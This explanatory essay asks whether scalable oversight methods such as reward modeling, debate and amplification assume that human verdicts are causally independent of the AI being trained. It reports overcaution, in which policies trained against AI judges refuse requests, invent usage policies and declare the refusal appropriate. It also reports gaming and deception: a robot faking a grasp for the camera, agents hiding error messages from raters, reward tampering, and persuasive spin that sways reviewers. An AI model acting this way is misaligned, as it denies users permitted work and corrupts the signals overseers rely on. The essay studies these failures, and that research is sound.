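# Does scalable oversight assume that human judgment is independent of the AI?

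## Training AI on human verdicts

Scalable oversight is a family of proposals for training AI systems on human judgment when the work is too hard for a person to check unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced the term with a narrower meaning. Its example was an office-cleaning robot that should throw away candy wrappers but set aside a stray cellphone. The robot could settle each case by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask about every object, so it has to learn to behave well from a few answers. The people in this example know the right answer but don't have time to give it for every object. By 2022 the term covered a harder case. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably even after they reach broadly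 human-level performance, when they may know things their supervisors do not.

The overseer is the person whose judgment supplies the training signal. The verdict is what the overseer gives back, which can be a score, a preference between two answers, a choice of winner, or an answer for the AI to copy. The policy is the AI model in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs.

### Tasks without an automatic score

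Much machine learning needs no overseer. A program can check whether a game of Go ended in a win, or whether code passes its tests, millions of times using little compute. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call this kind of training signal "algorithmic" and note that most useful tasks lack one.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. An engineer would have to write the reward as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a formula that roughly captures the goal often produces behavior that scores well but satisfies nobody. Even a backflip is hard to specify. OpenAI's post about the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the developers took two hours to write a formula for a simulated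 robot's backflip. The resulting flip was less elegant than the one the robot learned from under an hour of a person's choices between video clips.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a theorem is crisp because experts reliably agree on whether the proof works, while deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy because reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzziness alone does little harm to training. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if nobody can write down the rule. The problem arises when human judgment on a fuzzy task is systematically flawed. A person's verdict may still be the best signal available, but approval no longer indicates that the work is correct.

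### Imitation and reinforcement

Training on verdicts is a loop in which the policy produces an output, the overseer rates it or supplies their own answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters accordingly.

In imitation learning, the overseer demonstrates a task and the algorithm trains the policy to do the same. Labeling photographs and steering a robot arm by hand both produce such demonstrations. The method needs an overseer who can perform the task, but nobody can perform some tasks, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very inhuman shape, an example given by Christiano and colleagues (2017).

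Reinforcement learning needs only an overseer who can recognize good work. The policy tries things, each attempt earns a number (the reward), and the algorithm makes well-rewarded behavior more likely. But a policy may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person could watch. Christiano and colleagues (2017) therefore put a reward model between the two, a second AI model that learns to predict the person's verdicts and then scores the policy in the person's place. Three processes run at once:

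- The policy acts, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards whatever the reward model scores highly.
- Pairs of short clips of the policy's behavior go to a person, who picks the better clip.
- The reward model updates to fit all the choices collected so far.

Contractors in these experiments compared clips one or two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds per pair. Training the backflip required about 900 bits of feedback, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice in the background.

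A person can demonstrate a task without seeing the policy's attempt, but a person rating an attempt has to look at it first, and what they see can mislead them. In an early case described in the post from OpenAI, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the people watching. The robot did not have to intend this, because clips that looked like success won their comparisons and training reinforced the behavior in them. The developers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

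Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, turn this contrast into a measurement. In one of their set-ups the judge states a probability for each answer without hearing from the AI, and the AI earns reward for agreeing with the judge; this stands in for supervised learning, the family to which imitation belongs. In another, which they call Propaganda, the judge first reads a single argument from the AI for one answer. This stands in for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for the reward-model method when developers apply it to language models. The measure is the extra reward that an AI gets for arguing the truth:

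log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the judge's probability for the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the judge's probability for the false answer after the AI has argued for that one. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. If a judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, honesty has an advantage of about 0.29. In a small test on 100 grade-school math problems, with the 2024 model GPT-4o mini as judge, Propaganda gave honesty no greater advantage than the judge's unaided opinion did. The test is limited evidence because it used one weak judge and easy questions, but it shows that reading the AI's case does not always improve on the judge's unaided opinion.

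### Four proposals from 2017 and 2018

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gave the method used in the 2017 experiments the name "reward modeling" and built a research program around it. A human rater gives feedback on the policy's outputs, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The program assumes that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

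Recursive reward modeling, from the same paper, is meant for results that the rater cannot judge alone. An AI already trained by reward modeling on a simpler task helps the rater evaluate the next AI. If the next AI is to write a fantasy novel, for instance, the helper might summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, so the rater doesn't have to read the whole book.

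Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current AI answer them, and the person combines the results into one answer. The AI then learns to give that combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant in the next round.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, a method in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and each system's reward depends on winning. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

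In plain reward modeling, the rater judges the output without help. The other three proposals add help, and "scalable" means that this help should improve the overseer's ability to judge as the policy improves. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei have in mind tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where one person cannot understand enough of the situation to judge whether the AI did well.

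There is some evidence that help from an unreliable AI can improve human judgment. Bowman and colleagues gave people difficult exam questions, as well as questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which had a five-minute limit. Participants could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. Their accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher than the model's and up to 36 points higher than their own without help. These results are only a proof of concept, because they come from four people per task, after the researchers excluded one participant from each group who did too well alone.

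Of the four proposals, only reward modeling has become routine. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as still the predominant method where nobody can check output quality directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol proper in production.

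### The reviewer and the drug trial

Suppose a company trains an AI to analyze clinical trials. For each trial, the AI writes a report and is rewarded if a reviewer approves it. The reviewer is competent and honest but has no time to reanalyze the patient records, so most of what the reviewer knows about the trial comes from the AI's report.

Training will favor whatever raises the rate of approval. Sounder statistics might raise it, but so might using a confident tone, opening the conclusion with the one favorable secondary result, or leaving out an awkward number. The algorithm learns only from the reward, which is the same whether approval came from good analysis or from persuasion.

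There is a lot of room for this even in medical journal articles written by humans. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the abstract of a breast cancer trial with 400 patients, in which a new treatment did not differ significantly from an older one on the main outcome. The original abstract concluded that the new treatment was "at least as effective" and that the results slightly favored it. A neutral rewrite concluded that it was not more effective, and included the death rates that the original had left out, 35.4% on the new treatment and 33.5% on the old. Researchers call the original style spin. An earlier count cited in the paper found spin in about 60% of abstracts in a sample of trials with non-significant main results. Yun and colleagues connect it to publishing incentives that reward positive findings.

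Spin can sway even experts slightly. In *The SPIIN Randomized Controlled Trial*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract either with spin or in a neutral rewrite. Those who read spin rated the treatment as more beneficial by 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial as less rigorous, so some suspicion did not protect them. The effect is small, and the lower bound of the interval is close to zero. But if such ratings were a training reward, the version with spin would on average receive a higher reward than the neutral version, and a small, consistent difference is enough to influence reinforcement learning. Bowkis and colleagues similarly expect that when developers optimize AI research for human approval, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely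 to catch.

We can ask of each proposal whether it assumes causal independence, meaning that the AI affects the verdict only through the real quality of its work. The three proposals that help the overseer would help the reviewer in different ways. Recursive reward modeling would supply an AI assistant to check the statistics. With amplification, the reviewer would ask copies of the AI separate questions about dosage, dropouts and side effects, then build the conclusion from their answers. Debate would add an opposing AI that could win by mentioning the death rates. In all three cases, the reviewer would learn more about the trial, much of it from an AI.

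### When the reviewer is also an AI

Human verdicts are expensive. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes delegating them to a cheaper AI judge as a solution that is spreading quickly, and adds that such judges will typically be weaker than the systems they oversee. Those systems can still influence an AI judge, because its verdict also depends on what it reads.

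Yun and colleagues tested 22 language models, none newer than early 2025, on the trial abstracts and found that all were more susceptible to spin than the clinicians had been. This was true even of models that were good at spotting spin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified it with 97% accuracy when asked directly, but when it rated plain-language summaries of the abstracts, spin in the original abstracts still raised its estimate of the treatment's benefit by 2.47 points. Prompts that drew attention to spin could reduce the effect.

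Liu, Yu and colleagues studied text that, unlike those abstracts, came from models trained against the judge. They took a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to agree with it, and then used those judges to train other models. The models trained with judges that reason before scoring also scored very well with gpt-oss-120b. They did so by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and appending an assessment that declared the refusal appropriate. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, used this strategy to win about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The researchers had already added a rule against such outputs to the judges' instructions.

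Adding more judges helps only in some cases. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model on medical and science questions and found that a plain average of several AI judges' scores did no better than the best single judge. They did better than any individual judge with a scheme that gave more weight to confident judges and discarded answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. But disagreement can only expose mistakes that the judges do not share. The human audit in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) found ten harmful responses that the judge supplying the reward had approved with high confidence. None of the other AI judges compared, including frontier models, caught more than one.

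## What it means for a verdict to be independent

The AI that writes the drug-trial reports has to affect the reviewer's verdict, because a verdict that came out the same whatever the AI wrote would be useless for training. Causal independence is therefore narrower than complete independence. It excludes only the ways the AI can affect the verdict other than through the quality of its work.

### From the output to the record

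Between the policy and the training signal there is a chain of six links:

1. The policy produces an output, here a report on the trial.
2. The report has a certain quality. Its statistics are sound or unsound, whatever anyone thinks of them.
3. The reviewer sees something, usually the report and perhaps a few patient records.
4. What the reviewer sees changes their beliefs about this trial. They judge it by standards they already hold, such as how much weight a favorable secondary result deserves.
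5. The reviewer gives a verdict.
6. A database stores the verdict, and the training algorithm reads the database.

If all goes well, an error in the survival analysis shows up in the report, the reviewer notices it and rejects the report, and the database records a rejection. But the AI can also affect the verdict in other ways, each of which is an influence path. A confident tone can change the reviewer's beliefs without any change in the analysis. A hundred reports that all open with a secondary result can shift what the reviewer accepts as normal. A forty-page appendix can use up the reviewer's attention, and an AI with access to the database could change the record without involving the reviewer.

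Most of these routes share steps with the route we want. The quality of the work affects the verdict only through what the reviewer sees and then believes, so a designer who stopped the report from affecting the reviewer's beliefs would also stop quality from affecting the verdict. A useful independence condition therefore concerns particular routes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) makes the same distinction inside a reward model, separating the route to the predicted reward that starts from the features that make an answer good from the route that starts from features such as length and style. The second route leads to reward hacking, where work receives a high reward it does not deserve.

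To test for an influence path, one has to change the output and leave its quality alone. Watching which reports win approval is not enough, because confident reports may do well simply because they are more often right. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a farmer's sprinkler. The days on which the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes also had a certain season and a certain amount of rain, so they are a poor guide to what ten minutes of sprinkling does to the pavement. The farmer learns more by setting the sprinkler to ten minutes regardless of the season. Causal inference writes this kind of setting as "do", and with it we can state causal independence as a formula:

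P(V | do(O = o)) = P(V | do(O = o′)) whenever q(o) = q(o′)

Here V is the verdict, O is the output, and q is the quality of an output on the task. Two equally good outputs must have the same chance of approval. The experiment on spin by Boutron and colleagues in effect tested this condition, and the clinicians' ratings did not meet it.

### Paths, incentives and errors

An AI's output can influence a reviewer's verdict even when the AI isn't rewarded for that influence. Suppose the company collects the reviewer's ratings for a yearly audit and never trains on them. A confident tone would still raise the ratings, but the AI would not become more confident as a result. Using the ratings as a reward would create an incentive to influence the reviewer.

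Independence is different from accuracy. A reviewer who presses the wrong button in one case out of ten is inaccurate, but nothing written in a report can make that mistake more likely. A reviewer can also have a perfect record with an honest policy and still be easy to persuade, because the record covers only what the honest policy wrote.

Independence can also describe how two overseers' errors are related. If two reviewers each miss 20% of flawed reports and their mistakes are unrelated, about 4% of flawed reports will get past both, compared with 20% if they miss the same ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) therefore defines independence as a property of a pair. Two reviewers who had the same teacher can share a mistake that no AI caused, and two whose mistakes are unrelated can still each be open to persuasion by an AI.

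A small calculation shows why it matters whether a reviewer is inaccurate or influenced. Suppose policy A answers correctly 70% of the time and policy B 60% of the time. If the reviewer approves 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, whichever policy wrote them, A's approval rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 81%, and B's is 78%. Now suppose B writes persuasively, so the reviewer approves 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, while A writes plainly, and the reviewer approves 90% of its right answers and only 20% of its wrong ones. A's approval rate is then 69% and B's is 81%, so the less accurate policy gets the higher approval rate.

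| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 70% | 60% |
| Approval, same weakness for both | 81% | 78% |
| Approval, B's style influences the reviewer | 69% | 81% |

In the first case, training favors the better policy as long as the reviewer approves right answers more often than wrong ones. If the reviewer approves a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, a policy that is right with frequency q has an approval rate of b + q(a − b), which rises with q when a is greater than b. The reviewer's weakness still shrinks the gap between the policies from ten points to three, and detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence takes about eight times as many verdicts.

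In the second case, training favors the worse policy by a wide margin. B could be right only 26% of the time and still match A's approval rate. Yet this reviewer makes fewer mistakes about both policies than the reviewer in the first case, 13% instead of 25% on A's answers and 27% instead of 30% on B's. Better average accuracy therefore does not guarantee a better training signal, because what matters is whether the error rates depend on which policy wrote the answer.

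Verdicts can depend on the AI even if the reviewer never changes. Suppose a reviewer always skips the dosage tables. An AI whose mistakes all fall in those tables will get more of its wrong answers approved than an AI whose mistakes fall elsewhere. Independence therefore requires both that the reviewer apply a fixed rule and that the rule give equally good outputs the same chance of approval.

### When influence earns reward

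A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem as variables connected by arrows. Squares stand for the AI's decisions, diamonds for the reward it maximizes, and circles for everything else. An arrow from one circle to another means that the first variable can affect the second. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams to work out whether an AI would use its decision to control some variable X. It would do so only if controlling X were both useful and possible.

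Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The user's opinions before any recommendations affect the clicks, but the system cannot change them. It can change the user's later opinions, which also affect the clicks. If emotional users click more predictably, posts that stir strong emotions may earn more reward.

The formal concept is the *instrumental control incentive*. It exists for X if, under every optimal policy π*,

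E[U(X_d) | c] ≠ E[U | c]

U is the total reward and c is what the AI knows when it decides. U(X_d) is the reward in a hypothetical case where X takes the value that some decision d would give it, but d has no other effect. If the expected values of U and U(X_d) given c differ, the AI's effect on X matters to its reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to influence X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward.

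They connect this to the worry that an advanced AI would manipulate its human overseer for reward, which they call an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behavior. In the drug-trial case, the report affects approval by changing the reviewer's beliefs. But an honest AI's sound analysis earns approval the same way, so any working system of human approval will allow an incentive to influence beliefs. To find the harmful part, we have to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the presentation and examine only the second. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a suitable measure, the path-specific effect, which is how much an action changes the reward through chosen causal paths alone. Some training methods use it to remove the incentive, but they need a causal model in which the paths are separate, and a single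 sentence in a report can both inform and persuade.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an arrow in a diagram means only that one variable *may* depend on another, so a missing path can rule out an incentive but a path that is present cannot establish one. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. For example, a diagram of the review process could not show whether a confident tone adds a tenth of a point to a rating or three points.

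An AI can also influence someone without any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "manipulable" if deliberate action can easily harm it and "stable" if side effects are unlikely to. Their example of something that is both is a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet. If a reviewer's judgment is both manipulable and stable, removing the AI's incentive to influence it is enough to protect it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but say that nobody knows how to prove that a system is stable.

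### One mistaken belief or a lasting change

The tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues has two versions of a small grid world, which correspond to two ways of influencing an overseer. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its designer wants only diamonds.

In one version, the program rewards rocks by mistake until the agent walks past a user, who corrects the mistake. Tiles on the floor also switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between plus one and minus one. The best strategy for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent is to make both rewards positive and then collect everything. This changes the reward function, the rule that turns what happens into reward. When people's feedback trains that rule, an agent can change it by changing the feedback, which is called feedback tampering.

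In the other version, the rule stays the same, but the agent can give it false information. When the agent steps on certain tiles, fake diamonds appear in its view, and the program rewards it for diamonds that do not exist.

A report that describes a drug as "at least as effective" is like the taped pictures. It may give the reviewer a false belief about one trial, but it leaves the reviewer's standards intact, and checking the patient records could correct the belief. If, after hundreds of such reports, the reviewer no longer expects to see death rates in the conclusion, that change affects every later verdict, including verdicts on other policies. It is also harder to notice, because the reviewer does not feel that anything is missing.

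The standards are also harder to protect with a better reward. Farquhar and colleagues call something "delicate" if it is both manipulable and hard to specify a reward for. A company can check whether the reviewer believes a false number, but it would struggle to specify how skeptical the reviewer should be of secondary results and then reward the AI for producing that level of skepticism.

The two kinds of influence can overlap once there is a reward model. A reviewer who mistakenly approves a report may discover the truth about the trial a week later, but the approval is already in the database. Unless someone removes it, the reward model will be trained on it and may approve similar reports. A brief false belief can therefore have a lasting effect on the standard used to train the policy, even if the reviewer's own standard doesn't change.

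### Learning a goal while pursuing it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that acts to maximize a reward function while still learning what that function is. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The child can earn 10 points with the banking goal and 1 with the medical goal.

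A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function is a fact about the world, which the AI can discover but cannot change. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all possible worlds μ

R is a reward function and h is the history of the AI's actions and observations. The AI's actions can only help it find out which world it is in. If the parents always agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because either parent would reveal the same fact.

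The weaker condition is that the process is *unriggable*, which means that the expected reward function is the same whatever the AI does. Suppose each parent chooses between "banker" and "doctor" by a separate coin toss. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the child can still influence the result, because if the tosses come out so that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines the career.

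The process becomes riggable if the child knows in advance that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then asks the mother, and would do so even if asking her lost it one point under both goals, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. In that case, the child gives up a point whichever goal is right in order to be given the easier one.

The child may also avoid learning. In a simulated version, the agent can predict that both parents would say "doctor", but its reward function changes only if it asks. Until then, it gives each career half the weight. It never asks and goes straight to the money, with an expected reward of 4.9. Its reward under the doctor's reward function is −0.1.

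An AI can sometimes still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe an AI that will play white or black in chess depending on a coin toss. By default, it gets a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can change the rule so that it gets a reward if the other side wins. Either way, there is a one-half chance that the rule will reward a white win, so the process is unriggable. The AI still gains by changing the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

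We can replace the parents with two reviewers and let the AI choose which one receives its report. If the AI can tell which reviewer is more lenient, it can rig what the reward model learns. If the reviewers differ in ways the AI cannot predict, its choice still affects what the reward model learns, but does not change the result on average. The choice makes no difference only if both reviewers would give the same verdict.

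Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. The 2017 experiments with human preferences worked this way, since people kept supplying choices while the policy trained. The conclusion concerns what an optimal agent could gain, and the simulated robots could do little to affect the people who watched their clips. Still, a designer who wants to keep correcting the reward cannot expect the process to be uninfluenceable too. Everitt and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" for learning whose expected result does not depend on the agent's actions, which Armstrong and colleagues call "unriggable".

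### Compared with doing nothing

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the fact that people's evaluations change over time, with or without AI. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, which covers whatever affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. They then imagine a policy that always does nothing. The person's reward function is uninfluenceable if, for every policy π,

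P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | do nothing)

A reviewer's standards may change for many reasons, such as age or a new textbook. Under this definition, they are uninfluenceable if they would change in the same way whatever the AI did. The AI has an incentive to influence the reviewer if every optimal policy makes the reviewer's evaluations develop differently than they would have under the do-nothing policy.

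In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The AI loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points for each one after that. If training counts Bob's rating at each step, influencing him produces a net gain only over three steps or more, so an AI that optimized only for the near future would leave him alone. Optimizing for the near future does not always prevent harm, however. In another example, clickbait earns the most reward at the first step and damages the user's trust afterwards.

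This definition of an incentive is broader than that of an instrumental control incentive. Suppose an AI earns reward only for short reports, and reviewers who read short reports become less thorough. The change in the reviewers doesn't affect the AI's reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive on their thoroughness. Carroll and colleagues would still count the effect, because every policy that earns the most reward produces it. They chose the broader definition because side effects can be harmful too. The narrower concept is better suited to asking what training rewards, but it can miss real changes in the overseer.

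The do-nothing comparison fits a reviewer poorly, because a reviewer's job is to learn from what the AI produces. If θ includes beliefs about the trial, every informative report influences the reviewer, and the condition fails even when the AI is honest. If θ includes only standards, the condition makes sense, but someone has to decide which of the reviewer's views are beliefs and which are standards. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change in the reward function, but that existing reward-learning methods mix the two and separating them would be very hard.

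The definition also leaves open whether an influence is bad. The same paper describes Diana, who is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but is glad of the nudges once she has exercised. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories. An AI that taught the drug-trial reviewer to check how many patients dropped out would also change the reviewer's standards, probably for the better. Causal independence is therefore not always desirable, but it is what makes a high approval rate evidence of good work. A design that gives it up needs some other reason to trust the verdict.

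### Three questions for each proposal

The definitions disagree about side effects and about what to compare an AI's behavior with, but they lead to the same questions about a training method:

1. **Is there an influence path?** We need to know whether the AI can change the verdict by some route other than the quality of its work. If it cannot, no incentive to influence the verdict can arise.
2. **Does training reward its use?** This depends on which verdicts become reward, on how far ahead the policy optimizes, and on whether influence raises approval more than better work would.
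3. **Does anything in the design oppose it?** An opponent or an assistant that helps the reviewer also affects the verdict, so the first two questions apply to it as well.

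## Reward modeling: the rater is treated as a fixed source of labels

In reward modeling, nobody helps the rater or argues against the AI. Whether the method requires the rater's judgment to be causally independent of the AI therefore depends on how it turns the rater's choices into reward.

### From choices to scores

Suppose the drug company trains its AI this way, with a reviewer choosing the better of two reports on the same trial.

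To fit a reward model to a few thousand such choices, an algorithm needs a rule that connects them with scores. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(a) is the score of output a. Two outputs with the same score each win half the time. An output that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of their comparisons, and one that scores three points higher wins 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins. The algorithm looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

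Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other. With this adjustment, the predicted chance that the rater prefers a given clip never exceeds 95%.

The formula uses the same function r in every comparison, and the rater reads it with noise that depends only on the difference between the two scores. The formula has no term for who the rater is, how many reports they have already read, or which policy wrote the reports. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that gives the method a strong guarantee when the assumption holds. If the rater sees everything and the supply of comparisons is unlimited, the rater's choices determine the total reward of every course of action up to a constant, which is enough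 to identify the best policy.

Now suppose that a confident tone makes a report look better by some amount δ. The reviewer's choices then follow

P(a preferred to b) = σ([r(a) + δ(a)] − [r(b) + δ(b)])

This has the same form as before, so the algorithm will fit r + δ and treat it as the reward. The fit can be perfect, and checking the reward model against more of the reviewer's choices will not reveal the problem. Collecting more data averages out random errors but does not remove δ.

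There is direct evidence that raters' choices depend on more than the quality of the work. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that priming people with different beliefs about an agent's capabilities produced a statistically significant change in their preferences. Leike and colleagues also acknowledge that when people reward an agent with numbers, the numbers often depend on its current policy. For example, a reviewer might praise a mediocre report because last week's was worse.

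### Two assumptions that do not mention influence

Leike and colleagues say their research program assumes that we can learn user intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior.

Neither requires that the feedback be unaffected by the AI. The first is about whether a model can extract intentions from data, and the second is about how much work the rater has to do. Both could be true of the drug-trial reviewer, who may find a survival analysis much easier to check than to carry out and still be more likely to approve a report that sounds confident.

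The second assumption fails when the task is to answer a yes-or-no question, because checking the bare answer is as hard as answering the question. The paper argues that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. But an explanation also gives the AI a way to influence the user's judgment through persuasion.

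The paper does discuss influence under the heading of reward hacking, where it distinguishes two kinds. In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits a reward function that gives high reward to bad behavior. In *reward tampering*, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The paper lists four things the agent might tamper with:

- the feedback that trains the reward model
- the observations that the reward model uses
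- the code that implements the reward model
- the machine register that holds the reward

Leike and colleagues give the example of *Super Mario World*, in which a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. They call such examples somewhat contrived and think careful software design might prevent them. They add that developers might also have to protect the integrity of the feedback.

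Good software can protect a database of verdicts, but a persuasive report can still sway the reviewers, who have to read it. The paper also recommends agents that plan ahead and judge every possible future by their current reward model, so they gain nothing by changing it later. But if persuaded reviewers supplied the labels, the current reward model already favors persuasive reports. The research program therefore treats tampering with feedback as a danger, but its basic method depends on there being little of it.

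### Labels collected once or throughout training

A developer can collect all the labels before training the policy (offline) or keep collecting them while the policy trains (online).

Offline labels have the advantage that the policy cannot affect them, because people made them before it existed. But they are also known to fail. When Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong with labels from only the start of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Leike and colleagues reproduce a similar result by Ibarz and colleagues, who froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and used it to train a new agent. The reward model's scores rose during training while the real game score collapsed.

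This happens because the reward model has learned only from outputs like those raters saw. As the policy improves, it produces new kinds of output, and the reward model scores some of them far too highly. With online labels, raters see these outputs and mark them down, and the reward model learns to score them lower. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to continue during training.

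The drawback of online feedback is that reviewers judge the outputs of a policy that earlier labels shaped. Their feedback can correct the reward model's mistakes only when they recognize them. If the reviewers are fooled too, or have come to see spin as normal, the new labels confirm the mistakes.

Carroll and colleagues describe the choice as one between two versions of the same person. A frozen reward model represents the rater as they were when they gave the labels. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and it may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. An AI optimized instead for the ratings a person gives as things happen can get higher ratings by changing the person, as it does with Bob and the conspiracy theories. In their analysis, neither option removes the incentive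 for undesirable influence.

Experiments with simulated raters cannot show how much the AI affects the rater, because a rater whose verdicts are correct by definition cannot be misled. Christiano and colleagues ran many of their tests with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds of labeling and training, with a large, fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. These simulations are still useful for studying mistakes in the learned reward model.

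### A rater who sees only part of what happened

Reward modeling can reward deception even when the rater's standards never change. Lang and colleagues imagine a rater who sees only some of the evidence, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The rater then tends to choose whichever log suggests the higher total reward. They call this rater "stateless", meaning nothing the AI does alters the rater's reward function. Standard RLHF here learns G_obs, the total reward the rater would expect after seeing the log, rather than G, the true total reward of a course of action.

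The gap between the two can go either way:

Overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)
Underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it increases the rater's average overestimation and looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the rater's average underestimation but does worse in reality. Lang and colleagues prove that when observations contain no randomness, a policy that is optimal for RLHF but not truly optimal must show at least one of these, compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not choose.

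In one example, an AI installs graphics software for a person who reads the log, and it can add a command that suppresses error messages. Skipping the installation is worth 0 points, a failed installation with a visible error −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error −6. If the log contains no message, the rater has to guess whether the AI skipped the installation or hid a failure. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure will value the silent log at −1.2. Hiding the error is one point worse than showing it but looks 3.8 points better to the rater, so training rewards hiding it. This stops only when the rater thinks a silent log conceals a failure more than five times out of six. In simulations of this example, the learned behavior switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging exactly where the theory predicted.

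Making the rater more suspicious does not necessarily solve the problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally prints nothing, but the AI can turn on a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater distrusts silence too much, the AI learns to print the log every time, a failure called overjustification. Similarly, a drug-trial reviewer who assumes that short reports hide something may end up getting a forty-page appendix with every report.

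These examples are deliberately small, and the theorem concerns optimal policies with unlimited data. The model also leaves out cases where the AI directly tells the rater what it did, as an AI that writes reports routinely does.

If developers knew exactly what a rater sees and believes, they could correct for some of the rater's errors. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four simulated cases. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. In the fourth case, the rater's choices were compatible with more than one reward function, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI was suppressing errors. Developers therefore can't learn from any number of comparisons how much the rater would mind the suppression.

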